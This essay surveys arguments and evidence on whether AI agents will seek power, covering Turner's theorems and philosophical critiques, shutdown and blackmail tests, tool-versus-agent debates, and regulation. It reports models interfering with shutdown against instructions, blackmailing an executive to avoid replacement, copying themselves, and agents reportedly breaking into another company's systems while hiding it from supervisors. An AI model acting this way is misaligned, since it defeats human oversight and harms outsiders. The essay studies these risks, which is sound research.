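Zador thought Russell had picked an unnatural case. Alex Turner tried to work out mathematically how common such cases are. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) cite LeCun and Zador's article among the works that attribute worries about power-seeking to anthropomorphism. They set out to show that the tendency to seek power comes from the structure of the environment instead.

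In Turner and colleagues' model, an agent moves among a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns the most reward possible. The researchers asked what is optimal for most reward functions, rather than for a single one.

Suppose an agent can stay forever in any of three rooms or in a shutdown state. If it maximizes its average reward in the long run, it will go to the place with the highest reward. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four places. Shutdown gets the 4 in only six of those, so in the other 18 the agent does best by avoiding it. With 99 rooms, shutdown would be the best place in only 1% of assignments.

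The general proof starts with any reward function that makes the smaller set of options best. Swapping the rewards of states in that set with those of similar states in the larger set produces a reward function that makes the larger set best. Each reward function that favours fewer options therefore has at least one counterpart that favours more. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single final state, while a living player can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive at that point, including ones that look nothing like the game's real score.

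Whether an agent seeks power depends heavily on how much it values future rewards. An agent that cares only about its next reward gains nothing from having more options later, so it has no general reason to prefer having more of them. This agrees with the arithmetic for a system that values only its present answer.

Turner and colleagues define power as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. This definition does not by itself imply that agents would seek power. In one of their examples, the move that gives the agent more power is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

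### What the theorems leave unproved

The theorems are about optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. Trained systems are rarely optimal, and in most real tasks they can observe only part of the world. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both limits and add that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

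Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later removed the requirement of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They found that the tendency to seek power depends on whether changing a system's settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. Suppose a system can reach outcome A by shutting down, or B or C by staying on. If swapping A with B in any setting that leads to A makes the system choose B, and swapping A with C makes it choose C, then for each setting that ends in shutdown there are two that don't. A system can have this property even if its choices are mediocre.

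What a trained system wants may still differ from what these settings assume. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that trained policies will tend to seek power "insofar as" they optimize the reward function used to train them. That condition can fail, as it did when the CoinRun agent ran past the coin that earned its reward. Turner has since said that the original paper mistakenly treated reward as what a trained agent tries to maximize, an error he now warns against.

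The philosopher David Thorstad questions what the counting proves. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland," a large network of states where the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. With three rooms and 47 dream states, the best state lies in Dreamland for 94% of the ways of assigning rewards. By Turner's method of counting, most agents would now choose to go there.

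If that conclusion is right, engineers have an easy solution. If it is wrong, presumably a sensible agent would see that all the dream states are much the same and value them alike. But then we can't predict much about what the agent will choose by counting states, and the fact that shutdown is a single state gives us little reason to expect the agent to avoid it. A defender of the theorem could propose counting only differences the agent cares about, but that would require knowing something about its goals, which the theorem was meant to make unnecessary.

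Thorstad also doubts that a reward function is likely just because it is possible. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who would rob her, but that doesn't show Thorstad could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more permutations in which he is a criminal, but it doesn't make him any more dangerous. He expects a superintelligent machine with decent training data to learn, at least as reliably as he learned his own values, that disempowering humanity is worse than accepting shutdown.

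Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this by acknowledging that designers usually try to specify good rewards. The disagreement is then about how reliably training instils good values, and counting permutations can't settle that.

### Useful things that nobody pursues

Gallow and Thorstad both reject Bostrom's inference that if resources would help an agent achieve its goals, the agent will probably pursue them. Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Thorstad could use more money too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

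An agent might want some power without wanting as much as a catastrophe would require, which is enough that people permanently lose control of the world. Most people want to be paid, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which often seek power without trying to destroy all their competitors, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

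These are good objections to the claim that every goal leads to disaster, but they don't apply to the coffee robot, which values nothing besides fetching coffee. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he values things besides money, and those other values restrain him in the way LeCun's safeguard terms are meant to restrain an AI. His objection therefore depends on AI having similar values.

Thorstad thinks language models already avoid taking instructions too literally. Russell imagined a superintelligent system, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, that gave tumours to every living person to run medical trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, which refused and explained that its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering. This answer is evidence against the old picture of a machine that takes every instruction literally, but it is weaker evidence about what a model would do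 in the middle of a task, when nobody has asked it to consider the morality of its plan. Anthropic's Hacker-Opus, for instance, carried out attacks that its instructions prohibited.

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and supposes, for the sake of argument, that her desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. If she only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would be irrational because it would delay the milk. More generally, he proves that in a single choice between two actions, she is equally likely to choose either. With three actions, she has at least a 25% chance of choosing each one.

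Gallow finds that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, that preserve her desires, and that give her more choices later. But he finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. Staying alive may even leave more to chance than dying, if Sia is a new and disruptive kind of agent. He concludes that the biases he does find at best weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

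Gallow's results differ from Russell's partly because of what he counts as an outcome. He treats getting coffee after the robot has locked the door and getting it with the door open as different possible worlds. Random desires give each world its own value, so an agent might love the first and hate the second. Under that assumption, wanting coffee gives no reason to lock the door. But engineers want robots that value the coffee however it arrives, and the earlier arithmetic applies to those robots.

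Gallow is right that little follows if we know nothing about what an agent wants. But developers do know something, because they are trying to build agents that care about results. That knowledge can strengthen the argument that agents will try to preserve themselves, or weaken it if developers also succeed in giving the agents scruples.

Philosophers have questioned other parts of the argument. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, argues that an agent can be perfectly rational about means without preserving its goals. This conflicts with one of the few biases Gallow accepts. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's version of the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

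### When power is worth the risk

Tarsney defends a limited version of the thesis against Gallow and Thorstad. He describes an agent's position by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes, which is wider when the agent has more power.

Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In a weak position, an agent can give whichever one it likes a 50% chance, leaving 25% for each of the others. In a strong position, it can raise that chance to 90%, leaving 5% for each of the others. An agent that values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0 has an expected value of 0.625 in the weak position and 0.925 in the strong one. Tarsney proves that when one position widens the range of probabilities an agent can bring about in every direction like this, any agent will prefer it, whatever the agent wants, unless it is indifferent among all the outcomes.

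The agent in this example would also accept up to about a 32% chance of its worst outcome for a chance at the strong position.

Survival fits this description fairly well. An agent that stays switched on can usually do nothing and get the outcome that would have occurred without it, but it also has other options. The same is true of free information, since an agent can always ignore what it learns.

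Most real choices, however, open some options for an agent and close others. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One action lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise any single outcome to 25% and leaves the others at about 8% each. An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster should take the first action, because the second leaves about an 8% chance of the disaster. An agent that only wants one prize should take the second, which gives it a 25% chance of the prize instead of 11%.

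Neither action gives more power overall, because the two agents need different kinds of power. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict an agent's choices in every case without further information about its goals. This limits what anyone can infer from instrumental convergence alone.

The limit matters less as the available power grows. If an agent has a good chance of gaining the power to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, nearly every goal gives it a reason to seek that power, unless its prospects are already excellent or the attempt would sacrifice too much. If many people and machines can resist, the attempt is risky and may lose the agent things it wants. Tarsney thinks the thesis may then be of rather little use for predicting what AI will do. LeCun and Zador's faith in defensive AI is more relevant here than to Russell's toy model,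 because capable defenders would reduce the chance of success.

Gaining power doesn't have to mean taking it from someone else, either. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings. Each has complete power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any. Conflict begins when people want different toppings and won't give way. A machine with harmless goals might not need to take anything from us, but until the coffee robot delivers the coffee, its goal conflicts with that of a person who wants to switch it off.

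Both Tarsney and Gallow assume that agents maximize expected utility, which means choosing whatever does best on average by their own standards. One common reason for expecting this, which Levine explains, is that an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each trade until it is back where it started with less money. Competition might weed out such agents. Tarsney is sceptical of arguments of this kind, despite making the assumption.

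He also doesn't claim that AI systems will have random goals, or that aligning them will be very hard. But he says that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be "more than enough to worry about." Even a much weaker tendency than Bostrom had in mind could matter if the agent were capable enough.

### Tests of shutdown and blackmail

Researchers have begun testing whether language models behave this way. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an American non-profit, gave 13 models simple tasks on a computer that was due to shut down before the models could finish. In more than 100,000 runs, several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown to complete the task. The highest rate of interference was 97%, even though the instructions explicitly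 told the models not to interfere.

Little was at stake in these tasks, and nobody had asked the models to value their own survival. The models behaved much like Russell's robot, but there are other explanations. One is that developers train models to overcome obstacles and finish tasks, so a model might treat a shutdown as another obstacle without considering its own survival.

The model may also have resisted because its instructions were unclear. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind raised this possibility in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), which examined an earlier version of the experiment. The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but couldn't do both. When the researchers stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting.

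Schlatter and colleagues also found that the strength and clarity of the instruction made a large difference. Oddly, models obeyed it less often when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it came from the user. Unclear instructions explain much of the resistance, but they don't easily explain why one model interfered in 97% of runs after being told not to.

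Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several companies as email assistants at a fictional company. Each model learned that an executive planned to replace it and that the executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Instructions forbidding this kind of behaviour made it much less common but didn't eliminate it.

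The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so the rates are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary office work. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use. The models may also have recognized that the scenario was a test. When Claude Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning that it thought the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it thought it was in a test. This difference is worrying because it suggests that the model wasn't just playing along with an obvious test, although a model's statements about its beliefs aren't a reliable guide to them.

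Quanta Magazine argues that staging explains many of the best-known stories. Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in 2025 that a chatbot had copied itself to another server to avoid replacement, and that it really didn't want people to shut it down. The magazine traced the story to a test by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. The testers told the model to pursue its goal "at all cost" and said that nothing else mattered, and a company email explained how the model could copy itself.

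The criticism is fair, because telling a model that nothing else matters removes every safeguard from its objective. The testers had more or less rebuilt Russell's robot. Their test shows that a model can work out that it must keep running to finish a job, but not how often it would act on that conclusion during an ordinary task such as booking a flight.

The magazine also quotes the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, who thinks an AI could care about its own survival only if it had something like a body that it had to constantly maintain to keep from falling apart. On this view, self-preservation has to be a system's core concern and can't be a subgoal. That may be true of caring, but Russell's robot would be just as hard to switch off if it didn't care about its survival.

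Together, the tests partly support LeCun. Clear instructions act as safeguard terms and usually reduce the bad behaviour, sometimes to zero. But they are less reliable than a penalty in an equation, since some models did not follow a plain instruction that covered exactly their situation.

Similar trouble has also occurred outside staged scenarios. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 while pursuing tasks that OpenAI had set them in a test, according to *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026). They expected access to help with the tasks, which is all that an instrumental goal requires. Melanie Mitchell, who rejects the idea that today's models want to survive, told Quanta Magazine that a model with access to your bank account could still do catastrophic damage, even if it was only playing a role.

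## Whether people will settle for AI that does not act

If Hawkins's map, Karnofsky's tool or Bengio's predictor turned out to be possible and safe, people could avoid much of the trouble with agents by using one of these instead. For example, an AI with no access to a bank account can't empty it. LeCun's version of the no-goals reply doesn't offer this option, because he wants machines that act.

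Building AI that does not act helps only if people choose it over AI that does. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern predicts that they won't, arguing that agents will be more valuable to their users and more intelligent.

### The price of asking first

Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. Suppose a person's approval takes a fraction h of the total time, and AI makes everything else s times faster. The whole process then runs

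1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

times faster. However large s becomes, this can't exceed 1/h. If approval takes half the time, the process can at most double its speed.

As AI gets faster, companies gain more speed by removing the people who check its work. Suppose an analyst takes 30 minutes to write a report and a manager takes 30 minutes to check it. Dropping the check would double the speed. An AI that writes 100 times faster than the analyst cuts the total from 60 minutes to 30.3, nearly all of it spent on the manager's check. Dropping the check would then make the process about 100 times faster.

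The pressure to let AI act is strongest in high-frequency trading, where a firm that waited for human approval would lose to one that didn't. Gwern also describes "advanced chess," where people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't even grandmasters did well by picking among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, the human check was losing games, as results increasingly depended on the humans' mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

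The argument is weaker where speed matters less or mistakes do more harm. A plan for a new hospital, for example, can usually wait a week for approval. Airliners still carry human pilots, although Gwern doubts that pilots make them safer on balance. He allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks "the pressure will always be there."

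Some of that pressure comes from what people want done for them, not from speed. People use a route planner because they want to get somewhere, and Gwern points out that they would rather get there without driving, so even good directions are a substitute for being taken there.

### Choosing what to learn from

His other argument is that being able to choose makes a system better at learning and thinking. Suppose a laboratory wants to know the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees, at which a vaccine spoils. If it can choose each test temperature after seeing the last result, it can halve the range every time and find the answer to within a tenth of a degree in 10 tests. With random temperatures, it would need roughly 1,000 tests or more.

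Gwern finds the same advantage at every level of a neural network. Networks do better when they can concentrate on part of an input, spend longer on hard problems, or choose the examples they would learn most from. The Go program AlphaGo began by learning to predict human moves, the kind of training a tool might get. It then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, partly because it could explore positions that never came up in the human games.

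*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a much larger recent case, in which about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents tried different approaches, shared what they found and built on whatever looked promising. They reached a proposed solution in about 88 hours, then spent another 17 formalizing it and verifying it by computer.

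These examples are good evidence that a system has to make choices to be very capable, but weaker evidence that it has to act on the world, because AlphaGo explored board positions and the mathematical agents explored proofs. Gwern uses "action" so broadly that a network acts when it attends to one word more than another, and by that standard almost every modern AI system is partly an agent. The no-goals reply requires only that a system not choose its actions for their effects on people.

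The argument does count against Karnofsky's rule that a tool should treat its existing data as fixed, because somebody has to test the vaccine. The tool could propose each test and a technician could run it. This would take little effort for 10 tests, but at 10,000 a day the technician would be in the same position as the manager in the earlier example.

### An agent can always do nothing

Gwern also offers what he calls a "trivial proof" that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions, so everything a tool can do is among the things an agent can do. If T is the tool's set of options, A is the agent's larger set, and V measures how well each option performs, then

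max V over A ≥ max V over T.

Suppose answering from memory scores 70 on some task and searching for information first scores 85. The agent searches and beats the tool, which can only answer from memory, by 15 points. If searching lowered the score to 60 instead, the agent would answer from memory and tie with the tool.

The inequality is correct, but an agent has to find out which option is better. Gwern explicitly assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and runs long enough to benefit from its experiments. If it must try 20 useless actions 50 times each before giving up on them, it wastes 1,000 attempts. That hardly matters over a million tasks, but over 2,000 tasks it is half the work.

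The proof also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but training may produce neither. The agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun was able to pick it up. An agent with an unwanted goal might likewise be able to answer questions without taking other actions, but not be inclined to.

V also doesn't have to include everything people care about. The proof shows that taking away options can't improve the best score, but people who want AI that doesn't act are trying to limit the worst outcome. By the proof's reasoning, a guard with a gun is always at least as good as one without, since he can leave it in the holster, yet some employers prefer an unarmed guard.

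### Whether good thinking needs rewards

Steven Byrnes once liked the idea of a system that learns to predict and receives no rewards. In the discussion of his review of Hawkins's book, a reader asked whether a neocortex without a judge would make the perfect tool AI. Byrnes replied that he had been enamoured with something very similar for a month or two, and explained why he had lost enthusiasm for it.

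He had come to think tool AI would be less safe than he first believed. He also doubted that it would satisfy people, because they want robots and a life without work. Even if it were the right choice for civilization, he didn't think everyone could agree to stop there without conclusive proof that agents would cause a catastrophe.

His most important reason was that such a system might not be very competent. A system that only predicts keeps the ideas that turn out to be true, but some ideas come true because the system adopts them. If a brain's connection to an arm is working, "I will move my arm" comes true whenever the brain settles on it, so the brain can't use accuracy to judge whether moving the arm is a good idea. The same goes for "when I meet this kind of problem, I will break it into parts." Byrnes thinks a system needs rewards to learn which of these habits of thought are worth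 having. Without rewards, it could answer questions whose answers come to mind immediately, but it might struggle with problems that require it to brainstorm and abandon approaches that fail.

Reasoning models have since given him some support. DeepSeek's R1 learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, not by prediction alone. But its training rewarded correct answers, and a system can be rewarded for solving an equation without having any goal for what people do with the solution.

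Bengio and colleagues rely on this distinction when they consider whether AI that runs experiments and gathers information will outcompete theirs. They would leave such activity to the scaffold, the readable code around the predictor. If engineers train a component to choose which searches to run, the training should count a search as successful when it makes the predictor more accurate, not when it changes something in the world. Any documents the component retrieves must have their claims and facts marked in the same way as the original training text.

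This is a promising answer to Byrnes, because it lets the system learn how to think without rewarding it for steering events. It also reduces the delay that worries Gwern. A manager needs half an hour to check a report, but an automatic guardrail might take a few seconds.

The drawback is that the predictor can't learn from the effects of its own actions. Bengio and colleagues say that training it on live interaction, with feedback on the results, would bring back the pressure they are trying to remove. A company without that concern could train its agents on such feedback, which is probably valuable for work such as selling products or running a warehouse. The paper does not cover the design of a full agent, so how much the restriction reduces performance is an open question.

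### What became of Karnofsky's forecast

Karnofsky argued in 2012 that tools, not agents, should be our "default picture" of how artificial general intelligence would work. He seemed right for a while, because the language models that most people first encountered in late 2022 answered questions and left users to act on the answers. This was closer to his picture than to the self-directed machines his opponents had in mind.

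Even then, language models only partly resembled Karnofsky's tool. His tool would rank options by a stated measure and show how it did so, while a language model imitates people, including people with plans. Gwern writes that he had considered hidden agents inside tools a mostly theoretical worry until he saw how well GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text, could imitate an agent.

Companies then gave the models web browsers, memory and computers to operate. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and other researchers introduced in October 2025, gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. A system that only advised people on how to do these projects wouldn't have finished any of them. Anthropic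 published the figure in its announcement of the model, which suggests it thinks customers are paying for this ability. Bengio, too, has moved towards building an agent because companies kept asking for one.

So the forecast failed, though Karnofsky was right that programmers could choose whether a system displays its answer or acts on it. The same language model can answer questions in a chat window or operate a computer, depending on the code around it. Karnofsky took this as a reason to expect tools, but it also meant that a good enough tool was fairly easy to turn into an agent.

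Gwern lists one economic argument on the other side. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that specialized tools would win in the market despite the advantages of agency. Part of this has come true. Boudry cites Drexler's point that what looks like one AI system may be dozens of models, each started for a brief task, with no lasting entity behind them.

Agents that lack a single, lasting self can still work together to do damage. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They tried to hide what they were doing and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules.

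### Whether competition breeds selfish machines

If companies compete to sell agents, the competition might give AI the drives that LeCun and Zador said it would lack. Dan Hendrycks thinks AI is already going through natural selection, because AI systems differ from one another, some spread more than others, and new ones inherit features from old ones. The biologist Richard Lewontin held that selection requires only these three things, and in nature it usually produces creatures that look after themselves.

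Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but dog breeding meets them too. They borrow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the most Darwinian cases, offspring inherit small, random changes from a few parents, and nobody chooses who reproduces. AI development is less Darwinian because companies make large, deliberate changes, copy ideas from their rivals and decide which model to build next.

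Boudry and Friederich think it matters most who controls reproduction, so Boudry compares AI to domesticated animals. Domesticated doesn't mean safe, since breeders have produced fighting dogs as well as gentle ones, and an army could breed AI for killing. But as long as people choose which AI systems to reproduce, selection favours whatever traits they want, and few people want a machine that puts itself first.

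That would change if AI systems began copying themselves without supervision. Those that were better at finding computers to run on, avoiding deletion and taking resources from rivals would leave more copies, whether or not anyone liked them. Boudry and Friederich would expect this to produce, after enough generations, AI that fights being switched off. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry finds it strange that people worry more about instrumental goals than about natural selection, which he calls a proven way of producing selfish creatures.

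Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI that works out what its breeders are looking for and hides its selfishness from them. They object that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so selection can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair point about natural selection, but training could supply the first selfish motive, for example by imitation. Selection might then preserve that motive, because breeders can weed out only the selfishness they notice.

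In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argue that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its outward behaviour, which makes rare, catastrophic failures hard to find. Suppose a model fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of showing nothing wrong, but ten million tasks in real use would lead to about 100 such failures.

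Boudry answers that breeders worked this way for thousands of years, choosing dogs by how they looked and behaved without knowing anything about genes. That precedent isn't very comforting, because he and Friederich mention in their own paper that breeders' potatoes often turned out poisonous. An AI, unlike a potato, could also learn how it is being tested and change its behavior to pass.

Müller and colleagues add that AI systems have already replicated themselves without an explicit prompt, and have exploited weaknesses in other computers to copy themselves without authorization. They concede that this isn't yet the result of evolution. To evolve, the copies would have to vary, pass on their differences and keep spreading when people tried to stop them.

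AI may also take charge of its own evolution. Boudry and Friederich argue that a superintelligent system would plan its improvements rather than leave them to blind selection. That would remove the reason for expecting animal drives, but planning can also go wrong. Lo and Zhao model a population whose members each bet on one of two conditions, and only those who bet correctly reproduce. If the first condition occurs 70% of the time, the population grows fastest in the long run when 70% of its members bet on it.

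If only half do so, typical growth is about 8% below the best possible in each generation. If the members then improve themselves using an evaluator that wrongly treats 90% as the best share, their scores keep rising as they approach 90%, but their growth falls to about 14% below the best possible. Lo and Zhao prove that trying more variants only gets such a population to the wrong target sooner. Natural selection can eventually correct the mistake, because it responds to real results and not to the evaluator, but this may be slow.

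Companies can end up with troublesome AI without selecting for selfishness. Customers want agents that finish the job, so competition favours agents that don't give up easily. That persistence may be why some models resisted shutdown in Palisade's tests.

### What might hold people back

Competition doesn't always make products more dangerous. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Airlines that neglected safety could lose customers and lawsuits. Pan Am lost both after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988, and those losses contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades under strict rules.

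They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor, because it has many more uses and even its makers don't understand how it works. AI can also harm people who aren't its customers. Airline passengers care about safety because they are on the plane, but Hugging Face wasn't the customer when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

Liability law can give a company a financial reason to prevent harm to outsiders. Suppose that checking an agent's work costs $20 a task, and that one unchecked task in 10,000 does $1 million of damage to somebody else. The expected damage is $100 a task. A company that pays none of it saves $20 a task by dropping the check. If the company has to pay for all the damage, and the check would prevent half of it, the check saves the company $50 a task, which is more than it costs. Liability works for ordinary accidents, but it works less well for a disaster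 that does far more damage than the company could pay for, and not at all for one after which no lawsuit is possible.

Customers have their own reasons for wanting control. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* says that organizations need practical ways to control AI and monitor its behavior, and the company offers tools for testing agents. But customers who buy such tools are asking for agents they can control, not for AI that doesn't act.

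Microsoft plans to take the same approach with its own models. Its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, announced a team to build superintelligence that would be subordinate and controllable, according to Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*. In September 2026 the company published a draft code of conduct for its models, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. If training could instil this reliably, it would remove much of the danger from agents that never give up. But Microsoft wasn't yet using the draft in training, and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

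Some campaigners want AI development to stop at tools. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, argued in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that people should build powerful tool AI but not systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent.

*Scientific slop*, a 2026 paper about AI in genomics, gives reasons to doubt that this kind of restraint will last. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on limits for genetic engineering, but competition helped loosen them within a decade. The paper concludes that people give up a technology only where a substitute exists, where they have little to gain from continuing when others stop, or where regulators can control a bottleneck. It finds that AI meets none of these conditions.

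That may be too pessimistic about agents in particular. Tool AI can partly replace them, and it does so well for forecasting or diagnosis. Regulators can also monitor the enormous numbers of chips needed to train the most capable models, though that would no longer be enough once somebody publishes a model that anyone can download and connect to a browser. The condition about breaking ranks is the hardest to meet, as Gwern's arithmetic shows.

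A law could bind everyone in a country at once. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the most sweeping American ban so far. It would outlaw AI systems that surpass human intelligence, could overthrow governments, or have dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would create a federal agency to supervise the removal of such abilities, and would pause advanced AI development until the agency has set rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The United States would also seek agreements to ban superintelligence in other countries. Without such agreements, developers could move abroad.

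The bill hadn't become law by early December 2026. Its summary defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, whether or not it acts, so the bill doesn't distinguish tools from agents. It could therefore make a successful version of Bengio's predictor illegal, although he designed the predictor as the safe alternative.

A law aimed at AI that evolves would have a similar problem with definitions. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators can't use the distinction between AI that people breed and AI that evolves in the wild until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing a model together with the whole system around it.

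Supporters of restrictions also disagree with Byrnes about how much proof people need before acting. Müller and colleagues want regulation now, on the principle that uncertainty does not justify delay when the damage could be irreversible. Boudry replies that this principle leaves out what people lose by going without a technology, and he blames it for tens of thousands of deaths from fossil-fuel pollution in places that avoided nuclear power. He makes an exception for catastrophic risks and backs a ban on releasing AI agents that replicate themselves, which would still let companies sell nearly every agent they sell today.
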